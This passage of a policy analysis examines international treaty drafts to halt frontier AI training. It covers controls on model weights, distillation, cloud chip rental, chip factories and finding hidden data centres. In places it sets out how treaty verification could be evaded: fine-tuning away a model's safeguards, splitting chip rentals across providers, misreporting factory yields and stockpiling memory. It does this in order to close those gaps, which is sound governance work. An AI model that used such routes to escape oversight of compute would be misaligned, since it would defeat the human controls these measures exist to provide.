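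Miotti's 2023 treaty is the clearest of the drafts on this point because it bans transfer and possession as well as development, though inspectors would have no agreed right to check. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, regardless of how much compute it uses. This would cover effective changes that use less compute than MIRI's cap, provided that someone could tell in advance which changes increase capabilities.

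The Pause Button proposes "model locking", which encrypts the weights, and Aguirre proposes licensed chips. Both would make a stolen file useless, but neither would do much about existing models, because their owners already have unencrypted copies and tens of millions of chips that need no permission to run.

The agreement could go further without waiting for new chips by requiring each Party to register closed models above a set size, name the people responsible for them, keep the weights in declared data centres, and forbid publishing the weights or transferring them to non-Parties. Verification would be poor and would depend largely on insiders, but the rules would at least define a breach that insiders could report.

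### The American control on weights

The United States briefly treated some model weights as needing an export licence. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which mainly concerned chips but also created a category, 4E091, for the weights of what BIS called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* controlled exports of the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the control excluded open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. An exception let companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries export weights anywhere but countries under an arms embargo. The most advanced American models could be stored abroad only under strict security conditions.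 The rule also covered some weights produced outside the United States in facilities based on American technology.

The exclusion for weaker closed models meant that each new open release, even one from a Chinese laboratory, would have lifted the control from additional closed models. The exclusion was sensible, since there is little point in licensing a model when a better one is free to download, but it made the rule's scope depend partly on decisions outside Washington's control.

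BIS announced the end of the framework in May 2025, but the rule remained law for another eighteen months. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised to replace it. Commerce sent a rule on the subject to White House reviewers in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the framework was still legally in effect and that Commerce should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress.

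The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned that exporters of weights still faced some legal risk, because the government has five years to bring a case. In practice, nobody had to obtain a licence. A new rule formally abolished the framework on 19 November 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rule removed 4E091 and the provision on weights produced abroad. American sanctions and embargoes still apply to weights as they do to other technology, but no export control now applies specifically to advanced models.

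Restoring 4E091 unchanged would achieve little, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less compute than the rule's threshold. A threshold based on tested capabilities would work better for controlling weights than for controlling training, because a finished model can be tested before export.

### Data that passes through other countries

When a company sends weights from Frankfurt to Singapore, its computers divide the file into millions of small packets. Routers pass each packet along whichever path ranks best at that moment. The packets may cross half a dozen countries, and the route can change partway through the transfer. Each network on the way holds a packet for a fraction of a second. The sender usually doesn't know the route in advance and doesn't need to.

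Most of the duties a treaty could give a transit state for chips make no sense for model weights. The 14-day notice period in the MIRI draft would be over a thousand times longer than the transfer, and the transit state has no warehouse to inspect. If the sender has encrypted the file, network operators can see its approximate size and the addresses at each end, but not the contents. A terabyte isn't suspicious, since companies routinely send that much when they back up data.

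American export rules largely ignore the countries in between. An item that passes through one country on its way to another counts as an export to the destination. Since 2016, the rules have also excluded some encrypted transfers altogether. Sending unclassified technology or software is not an export if all of the following hold:

- the data stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party has the means to decrypt it;
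- the encryption meets a recognised US government standard or is at least as effective;
- nobody intentionally stores the data in Russia or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

Data that merely passes through one of those countries on the internet doesn't count as stored there. But anyone who gives a foreign recipient the key, knowing that this will release controlled technology without the required licence, needs the same authorisation as for sending the technology itself. BIS had classed weights as technology, so the exclusion would presumably have applied to 4E091. The exclusion has mattered much less for weights since that category was abolished.

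This is reasonable for ordinary business data, but a treaty that copied it would have a serious gap. A company could legally store an encrypted copy of a model in a non-Party state years before it planned to use the model there. It would then only need to send the key, which for a common type of encryption is 32 bytes long, short enough to read out over the telephone. For weights, the agreement should therefore count storing an encrypted copy as a transfer and regulate who holds the keys. It could leave out states that the data only passes through.

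### Publishing the weights

An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the most capable in early December 2026, as measured by an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot launched the model on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later, on 4 November. Until then the company could still have decided to withhold them, but no government has been able to recall the model since.

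Supporters of open release point out that outside researchers can study an open model in detail, and that a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to a foreign company. Open models also make it harder for a few firms or governments to decide who may use AI. Inspectors from every Party to a treaty could also test the same file without negotiating access.

The main argument against publishing model weights is that it can't be undone. If a published model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can't correct existing copies or see how people use them. Users can also remove safeguards by training the model further.

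According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot tried to reduce the danger beforehand by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement, perhaps because much of hacking is general skill with software.

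Users could also put the missing material back. A standard approximation for the compute this takes is:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × number of weights used per token × number of tokens

Many large models use only a fraction of their weights to process each token (a word or part of a word). If a model uses 30 billion weights per token, training it on a billion tokens about cyberattacks takes about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. MIRI's cap on further training of existing models was not meant to keep safeguards in place, and it would not do so, because it is more than 500 times higher than this.

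For most models, the case for openness seems stronger, but it is weaker for a model that gives real help with weapons or attacks on infrastructure, because the harm from one bad release could outweigh the benefits of many good ones. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China start by agreeing open-weight standards for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Such standards would be easier to negotiate than a general ban, and China, whose companies publish the best open models, might accept them.

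Once negotiations looked likely to succeed, a company that expected to lose control of its best model could publish its weights before the agreement took effect. Governments could prevent this only by freezing publication when talks began, which would require national laws or a separate interim promise.

### Protecting weights from theft

The best-known security standard for weights comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues identify 38 ways to steal a model, including bribing employees and tampering with equipment before delivery. They define five security levels by the attacker that each would probably stop:

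1. amateurs;
2. professionals looking for an easy target;
3. criminal syndicates and insiders;
4. routine operations by the most capable states;
5. those states' highest-priority operations.

Even a laboratory at the top security level could lose its weights, because each level describes only a likelihood of stopping attacks. Nevo and colleagues expected reaching the top level to take years of further work. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not the most capable states.

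One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, so that such a large file takes a long time to steal. At 10 megabits a second, a terabyte would take more than nine days to leave, which gives guards a good chance to notice. But a company that serves a million users at once, each receiving 200 bytes of text a second, must send out 1.6 gigabits a second. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy the terabyte in under an hour and a half. The limit therefore works best on research computers and individual servers, and a busy service also needs to check that the data it sends out is text.

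A treaty body could verify many of these measures. Inspectors can test whether two people must approve access to the files, and whether the limit on outgoing data works. Good security would also support a ban on transfers, since a state could not easily blame thieves for a model that turned up abroad. However, a treaty also has to prevent a government from ordering its own laboratory to make a secret copy. The standards might not prevent this, because they were designed to protect the owner from outsiders, and the people who received the order would also run the security system.

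Verification may also make model weights easier to steal. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both work at sites where developers train new models, and the technical body would hold saved versions of some of those models. The draft forbids inspectors from removing storage devices or data from the site. It requires the technical body to have "robust security practices" but doesn't set a minimum security level. That level should be at least as high as the one required of developers, because the body would hold models from many of them.

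### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to one model, the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, to produce similar answers. The teacher's weights never leave their data centre. The student rarely matches the teacher in everything, but it can acquire much of the teacher's skill for a small part of the original cost.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Distillation is common among developers everywhere, and no law forbids it as such, although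 OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models.

American and Chinese accounts also differ on how much distillation has helped. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people who know the Chinese developers described it as one cause among several. Public evidence can't settle this, because one model's answers may resemble another's for reasons other than distillation, such as the amount of AI-written text on the internet.

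None of the compute limits in the drafts would stop distillation. By the formula above, a student with 30 billion weights needs about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to learn from a billion tokens of answers. Sixteen H100s could do this in a little over three hours. The MIRI draft requires a report at 10²² FLOP, so a developer could use more than fifty times as many answers without having to report the run.

A billion tokens would cost $10,000 at ten dollars per million. Companies that sell access to a model can look for customers who ask suspiciously systematic questions, but a developer can spread the questions over thousands of accounts. Checking customers' identities would make this harder, as would an agreement among the companies to share what they find.

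Under a halt to frontier training, distillation would mostly spread abilities that already existed, which is less alarming than a new and more capable model. It would still move those abilities from closed models in monitored data centres into small ones that can run anywhere, so an agreement that relied on supervising the closed models would gradually become less effective. The drafts could regulate distillation of any size from a closed model. Enforcement would fall mainly to the companies that own the closed models, because they can see the questions users send.

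### Renting chips in another country

A company that can't import chips may be able to rent them, and until recently American rules hardly addressed this. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS did require a licence to export chips on behalf of a Chinese company, for example one that would use more than half of a data centre's computing power, but a company that used a smaller share could often avoid the rule.

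The rule of 19 November 2026 that abolished the AI Diffusion Framework changed this. The same rule requires licences for chips sent to Singapore and four other countries, but its main control applies worldwide. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries.

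The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to about 750 H100s. The earlier framework let companies export more than twice that much without a licence as a small order. The new limit is still about 47 times the size of a covered cluster in the MIRI draft. Running at half speed with 8-bit numbers, 750 H100s would reach MIRI's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about sixteen days. The American rule was designed to slow a competitor, and a treaty would need a much lower limit.

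Several of its provisions would still be useful in a treaty:

- It applies to chips already installed. If a data centre starts to serve a restricted customer above the limit, National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, the operator must get authorisation for the change of use.
- It covers indirect customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this includes a tenant who trains or provides models for a Chinese company.
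- A data centre that refuses to say who its customers are creates a presumption that the supplier knows of a violation.

The last provision puts the burden on the people who have the information. A treaty body could do the same by treating a data centre as non-compliant until its operator identifies its large customers.

The rule allows exceptions. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and data centres that already provide significant computing to restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, is exempt if the exporter reports it. This exemption depends on how the chips are used, which a supplier can't easily check after delivery.

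Customers can also get around the limit by splitting the work between providers. BIS adds together "linked" data centres that share work as a unified whole. If a customer rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies and trained one model across all of them, the sites might well count as linked. But each provider would see only its own part, and the rule depends on what suppliers and operators know. A central record of large rentals, including customers' real owners, would show when one customer was renting from several providers.

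The rule also seems to leave out chips in the United States, because it applies to hardware that is exported, re-exported or transferred in a foreign country. A Chinese company that rented the same chips in Virginia would probably not trigger it. The rule doesn't affect distillation either, because a few dozen H100s can generate a billion tokens of answers within days.

BIS may have lacked the authority to issue parts of the rule. It had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export control law to cloud computing, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. WilmerHale reported on 18 November that the bill had some support from both parties but had not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A company could challenge the rule in court, and public comments on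 it are open until 19 January. For chips sold directly to China, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register also requires Chinese buyers to screen their own customers so that prohibited parties don't gain remote access.

Remote access gets less attention in the treaty drafts. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and mark only the MIRI draft as restricting cloud access for non-Parties, and only the Pause Button and *A Narrow Path* as requiring providers to check their customers' identities. The mark for MIRI is generous, because Scher and colleagues write in their commentary on the draft that non-Parties could still rent chips located in a Party. They mention a ban on this, or on the use of AI models over the internet, as an option for later.

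The draft's text is less clear than the commentary. Under Article I, only Parties may "own or operate" AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and non-Parties "are denied such access". Someone who rents a cluster and chooses what it runs could be said to operate it. On that reading, the draft already bans non-Parties from renting these chips, although Scher and colleagues evidently didn't intend it to.

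Monitoring the data centres that hold the rented chips is a reasonable way to control training, because the training limits there apply to every customer. But a customer could train a permitted model, download the weights and continue the work at home, beyond the reach of inspectors. The agreement could allow the rental but require the weights to stay in the data centre, so that the customer could use the model only remotely.

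Because access to chips is one of the benefits of membership, a full ban on rentals would give non-Parties a reason to join, which Scher and colleagues want. But it would also give those that stayed out a reason to buy smuggled chips and build data centres that nobody monitors. As long as most of the world's chips are in countries likely to be Parties, supervised rental looks safer than a ban.

Remote work can also involve several Parties. The commentary gives the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Article VIII makes each of the three states responsible for preventing banned research if any part of it takes place on its territory. The articles on training and chips have no equivalent rule, so if the employee conducted a training run on those chips, each government could wait for another to report it.

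## Support facilities: chip factories, memory, packaging, power and cooling

AI chips last only a few years, so a state that wants to keep training large models needs replacements, as well as buildings with enough electricity and cooling to run them. Support facilities are sites that provide these things without holding a covered cluster themselves. The drafts deal with chip factories in some detail but barely mention power and cooling.

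### From design software to cooling

Engineers design an AI chip with specialised software. A factory then prints the circuits onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, by projecting patterns of light onto it, a step called lithography. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The factory cuts the wafer into logic dies, which do the arithmetic. Memory makers stack other dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which delivers data fast enough to keep the logic dies working. A packaging plant then joins the logic dies and HBM on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

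Most of the chip figures in the table come from Epoch AI and from CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) names the software companies, and the transformer figure is from The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*. The ratings in the last column are rough.

| What a data centre needs | Main suppliers | Scale or waiting time | Difficulty of replacing it in secret |
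|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | No figure | Moderate, since people can copy software |
| EUV machines | ASML | A single maker | Very hard |
| Advanced logic | TSMC, with about 90% | About 3.3 million wafers in 2025; two to four years to build a factory | Very hard |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Sales of about $35 billion in 2025 | Very hard |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | Hard, but capacity grew almost fivefold in two years |
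| Networking | Nvidia, Broadcom and several others | No figure | Hard for the fastest equipment |
| Power | Many makers | About 128 weeks for a large transformer in the US | Easy for a small site, slow for a large one |
| Cooling | Many makers | No figure | Easy for a small site |

In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. Most of the other logic went into products such as phones and computers. Inspectors would therefore see mostly AI products at an HBM or advanced packaging plant, but mostly other companies' chips at an advanced logic factory.

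Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide. They expect this to change if violating an agreement comes to require less computing power. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers a new manufacturing method that needs no huge factory, but calls it speculative and notes that such methods have taken decades to mature. It would be easier to cheat by openly running a phone-chip factory and secretly making some AI chips there.

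### What the drafts cover

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, defines "AI hardware" to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling. But its rules on sales and transfers apply only to chips and chipmaking equipment, so a Party could buy any number of transformers or cooling units without telling the treaty's technical body.

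Article VI of the draft has the technical body monitor chip production and its "key inputs". Monitoring would start when a factory begins making the logic or the memory, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. The draft leaves much of the detail to annexes that nobody has written, including:

- which factories count as AI chip production facilities;
- what other "relevant hardware" the body should monitor;
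- which methods inspectors may use;
- the full list of controlled manufacturing equipment.

The Pause Button, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, has a more specific list of inputs, which includes EUV machines, design software, lenses, lasers, photomasks (the master patterns for each chip design), pure gases, quartz parts, and the tools for packaging and HBM. Suppliers would declare these items and keep tamper-resistant records of transfers. A company whose stock didn't match its records could lose access to further supplies.

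Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the MIRI draft and the Pause Button control exports of factory equipment, and only the same two cap chip production. They count three proposals that provide for factory inspections, all of them studies of verification methods. That count seems too low, because Al Ramiah and colleagues explicitly propose on-site inspections of factories and their suppliers, and MIRI's monitoring would hardly work without them. Under the Pause Button, inspectors would check factories' reported production against output logs and customs and shipping documents. The MIRI draft leaves its methods to an annex.

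### Counting what leaves a factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 offers one method of monitoring factories. It banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, but the Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile with a stage that resembled part of a banned one. American inspectors lived beside the plant for years and checked what left it. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a relevant missile, and X-ray some of them. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

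Exit checks worked well for missiles because a missile is too big to hide, but a standard wafer is only 30 centimetres across. It has room for about 60 logic dies the size of an H100's. If half work, one wafer is enough for 30 chips, nearly twice as many as the MIRI draft lets anyone keep undeclared. Factories process millions of advanced wafers a year, so even a very accurate count could miss one wafer.

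A stolen wafer is useless without memory and packaging. Each H100 needs about five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come from a different company than the logic dies. Inspectors could check whether the numbers of logic dies, HBM stacks and packaged chips are consistent. To hide a large diversion, people at several plants would have to falsify their records so that they matched.

The weak point is yield, the share of dies that work. A factory that reports a yield of 60 per cent when the true figure is 70 per cent could remove one working die in seven without creating a shortfall in its records. Article V of the MIRI draft treats defective AI chips as functional until the technical body certifies their destruction. Applying this rule to rejected dies would close most of the gap, provided inspectors watched the destruction.

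Inspectors also need to know which wafers hold AI chips. Scher and colleagues say a finished AI chip is easy to recognise by features such as its large HBM capacity, but an unpackaged die has no HBM attached. A register of photomasks would help, because a factory can't print a design without the masks for it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that factories know a lot about the designs they print, and that anyone can take a finished chip apart to check its performance.

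Monitoring chip factories requires no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspections as deployable now, though labour-intensive, and notes that they can't provide continuous monitoring. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests adding it. Factories would probably resist both, because their production methods are valuable secrets. Cameras that count wafers at a few fixed points would reveal less than inspectors walking along the production line.

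### Preparing lawfully for a breakout

A state could prepare for a breakout, a rush to build what the agreement forbids before others can respond, while keeping to the rules. Epoch AI estimates that factories make an AI chip's logic about 16 weeks before it ships and package it about eight weeks before. Each stage that a state completes in advance shortens the wait for new chips:

| What the state already has | Time until new chips ship |
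|---|---|
| No factory | Two to four years for construction, then about four months |
| A working factory and suppliers | About 16 weeks |
| Finished logic, HBM and a packaging plant | About eight weeks |

The MIRI draft covers some of these preparations. A logic die made for an AI chip probably counts as an AI chip even before packaging, so a Party would have to store such dies in a declared facility. HBM by itself probably doesn't count as an AI chip. It seems to fall under the rule for other advanced chips, which Parties may trade with one another without restriction. The technical body would know how much HBM a factory made, but no article would limit how much a Party could store.

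Stockpiling of this kind has already happened. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new American controls took effect, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). At eight stacks per chip, as in Nvidia's B300, that would be enough for about 875,000 chips. The stacks cost around $1.4 billion, which many governments could afford. Barnett warns that states may also stockpile finished chips if they expect a ban.

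A state can also prepare buildings. An empty hall with 100 megawatts of power and cooling is not a covered cluster, so nobody has to declare it. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem under an old IAEA rule, which let a state wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived to describe a new plant. The agency changed the rule in the early 1990s so that states report when they decide to build. An AI agreement could similarly require Parties to declare large data centres at the planning stage.

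These preparations would matter less in the first days of a breakout, because the MIRI draft leaves millions of chips in declared data centres. A government could expel the inspectors and start training on those chips. But other states would know where the chips were and could try to disable them. Stored parts and empty halls would let the government replace its losses, so these matter most if a breakout lasts for months.

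Scher and colleagues accept this weakness to keep access to AI. They estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep both because existing models are useful and because they expect good verification and strong enforcement to be enough.

### Limits on production and equipment

MIRI's first measure against stockpiling is a limit on how many AI chips the world may make each year. Article VI lets the Executive Council set the limit high enough to replace old chips and allow some growth. The council acts by consensus, so until the United States and China both agree on a number, there is no limit. It would be safer to write a starting figure into the agreement and require consensus to raise it.

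The article is meant to prevent excess production capacity, but it limits only output. A factory that could make a million chips a year but was allowed to make 200,000 would still have the machines to make the rest. Shortages now leave little spare capacity. CNAS reports that TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce, and that its most advanced capacity is booked through 2028. An effective halt to frontier training would reduce demand and could leave some of that capacity idle. The agreement should therefore count machines as well as chips.

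A strict limit would also be expensive. According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers spent about $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion the year before. Suppliers are investing heavily because they expect growth to continue. Under the limit, they would lose much of that money, and users would pay more for permitted AI services. A limit set soon would at least come before many of the planned factories open.

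MIRI's second answer is to control AI chip manufacturing equipment. Any sale or transfer, even within one country, would need the Executive Council's consensus. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment than about chips because a factory can produce chips for many years. They worry that a country could join the agreement, build a chip industry and then withdraw.

This rule would give the United States and China a veto over each other's factories. China could block a replacement lithography machine for Intel or TSMC, and the United States could block one for SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. The two might trade approvals, but an unrelated dispute could halt ordinary maintenance. The agreement could presume approval for a machine that replaces an old one under supervision, and require consensus only for additional machines.

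The equipment rule in Article VI also has a large loophole, because it does not restrict trade between Parties in equipment for non-AI advanced chips, and the same lithography machine can print a phone processor or an AI chip. A company could buy the machine to make phone processors and later switch to AI chips. Monitoring might catch the change, but the state would already have the machine. A control list based on what equipment can do would be harder to evade than one based on its intended use.

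The draft also doesn't require equipment makers to report how many machines they build. A company that makes lithography machines for its own factory might never sell or transfer one. The IAEA's 1997 Additional Protocol addressed a similar gap. The agency's standard agreements covered nuclear material, so a state could make the centrifuges that enrich uranium without reporting them. A state that accepts the protocol must declare where it makes centrifuge parts and on what scale, and report exports of listed equipment.

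The protocol only helps while a state applies it. Iran stopped doing so in February 2021, and the agency later reported that it had lost track of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges. Inspectors who return after a gap can count the machines they are shown but can't be sure how many others exist. An AI agreement would face the same problem with lithography machines, though they are much larger and fewer than centrifuges. Governments should begin keeping records of the machines before negotiations start.

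### Taiwan

TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, which most governments don't recognise as a state. The MIRI draft suggests an inspection arrangement like Taiwan's with the IAEA. This would let inspectors in but leave Taiwan's position under Article VI unclear. If Taiwan counts as part of China, as Beijing maintains, China would have to open TSMC's factories to inspectors, which it has no power to do. If Taiwan counts as outside the agreement, Parties would by default refuse to sell it chipmaking equipment. The arrangement would have to treat Taiwan as a Party for the trade rules as well as for inspections.

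Such an arrangement has precedents. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002, shortly after China, as a "separate customs territory". It also takes part in Pacific fisheries management as a "fishing entity". Both arrangements let Taiwan accept obligations directly without requiring anyone to recognise it as a state.

Security would be harder to settle than Taiwan's legal title. The technical body would share what it learned with Washington and Beijing, so Taiwan would give details of its most valuable industry to a government that claims the island. To limit that risk, inspectors from other countries could work at TSMC and pass on only counts of wafers and chips. China would have to accept less information about TSMC than it might want, and would probably demand the same limits at SMIC.

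Taiwan would also have no vote on a production limit that fell mainly on its largest company. The United States and China could agree to reduce TSMC's output, or China could refuse to let that output grow. Taiwan could reasonably ask for compensation and a seat in the discussions. The draft lets the Executive Council invite other Parties to join its debates but not to vote, and Taiwan would need to count as a Party to be invited.

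Advanced chip production is slowly becoming less concentrated in Taiwan. TSMC's first factory in Arizona already makes advanced chips, and the company plans five more there as part of a $165 billion investment, according to CNAS. Factories in Arizona would be easier to bring under an agreement because the United States would be a Party. But inspectors would have to monitor each new site.

### China's own supply chain

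China is building a second supply chain that doesn't depend on TSMC. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend 950PR without EUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Huawei was aiming for about 750,000 of these chips in 2026, fewer than its customers wanted. SMIC produces a higher share of defective dies than TSMC does. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on China than chip design.

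That capacity may grow quickly. Chinese firms plan to increase their output of advanced chips from under 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one or two years, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). These appear to be monthly figures. If so, China's output would rise from about 7 per cent to more than a third of the number of advanced wafers the world made in 2025, although its wafers would yield fewer and slower chips. The plan is ambitious, but the companies have money to invest. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Ma, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*, 2026).

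Chinese chips are already numerous enough to matter to an agreement. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at one site in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Huawei rates each chip at about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, roughly half the speed of an H100. At half its chips' rated speed, the site could reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest limit in any draft agreement, in about five months. DeepSeek intends to use the site to run models, but inspectors would need to check this.

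If China joined, the technical body could monitor SMIC much as it monitored TSMC. This might be difficult where ownership is unclear, as Tom's Hardware reports is the case for two dedicated factories Huawei is adding. A register should therefore list every site and not rely on companies to report their subsidiaries. SMIC's low yields would also make it harder to tell whether missing chips were defective or had been diverted.

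If China stayed out of a treaty, other governments could no longer stop its chip production by closing a few factories elsewhere. They could still slow it by withholding EUV machines and HBM, as they do now. For anyone who wants a treaty, American export controls therefore involve a trade-off, because they limit China's chips today but give China a strong reason to build a supply chain that outsiders can't monitor or shut down. Barnett treats the present concentration of the supply chain as an advantage that governments could lose and would find hard to regain.

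### The case for leaving power and cooling alone

Some power equipment looks like a good target for controls. The Next Web reports that the largest transformers now take three to five years to arrive, and Power Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code* reports that turbine makers are short of blades and rotor forgings. If suppliers needed permission to sell transformers and turbines for data centres, a state would find it harder to prepare large sites in advance.

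But data centres use the same electrical equipment as factories, hospitals and power companies, so officials would have to separate data-centre orders from the rest. The United States imported more than $70 billion worth of transformers, switchgear and lithium-ion batteries for data centres in 2025, according to Coalition for Prosperous America's *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*. RMI's *Solving the Gridlock* says shortages are already raising electricity bills and threatening reliable supply. Extra paperwork could therefore delay repairs to the grid.

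Buyers could also switch to other equipment. A data centre that can't get a large gas turbine can use several smaller engines, which arrive in one to three years instead of two to four, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*. Small sites don't need specialised equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a site with 100 H100s can use the kind of packaged air conditioning found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. That site would be six times the largest size MIRI allows to go undeclared.

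The drafts are probably right not to license ordinary power and cooling equipment. Recording large orders is more useful because sales can go ahead while the treaty body asks what the equipment is for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' documents to help find hidden data centres. The fastest networking equipment deserves closer attention because it has fewer ordinary uses and lets thousands of chips train one model.

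An agreement can leave ordinary goods off its lists and still ban some uses of them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The convention sets reporting and inspection rules for listed chemicals, often only above a certain quantity. Isopropyl alcohol, which is used in disinfectant and can also be used to make the nerve agent sarin, isn't listed, and companies can sell it freely. But the convention treats any toxic chemical or ingredient intended for a weapon as a chemical weapon, so a government that buys the alcohol to make sarin breaks the treaty.

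The 1985 treaty that created the South Pacific nuclear-free zone bans the stationing of nuclear weapons but has no rule for support facilities such as military communications bases. Australia could therefore join and keep the station at North West Cape, which sent messages to American submarines. The omission made the treaty acceptable to Australia, but it let a member help operate nuclear forces that it could not host. An AI agreement could avoid this without licensing power stations and cooling plants. It could forbid Parties from knowingly supplying electricity, cooling or network links to an undeclared cluster, including one across the border in a non-Party.

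## Finding undeclared data centres

Inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about, so every other rule in an agreement depends on finding undeclared ones. Even a small omission could matter. The United States has more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). If it had left 1 per cent of its share undeclared at the end of 2025, the missing capacity would have equalled roughly 140,000 H100s. Running at half their maximum speed with 8-bit numbers, those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about eight days.

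*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, would require Parties to locate existing chips as well as track new ones. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would satisfy rivals, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

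### Chips with no known location

Epoch AI has identified owners for 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that it has traced only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total, to a particular data centre. It groups 1.12 million of the chips without a named owner under China and the other 3.36 million under everybody else. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the roughly one million chips that may stay unexplained as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

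Epoch AI estimated that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. These figures seem to measure computing capacity, not individual chips. Epoch AI assumed that a chip takes three months to go from sale to use. On that assumption, the other 4 million or so H100-equivalents were in transit, in storage or awaiting installation, where they drew no power and satellites could not see them.

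Most of the unnamed owners are probably legitimate. Epoch AI mentions smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and national laboratories. A government could order all of them to register, but an owner's name doesn't show where the chips are. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's warning that its map misses many sites under 100 megawatts, which could add up to significant computing power.

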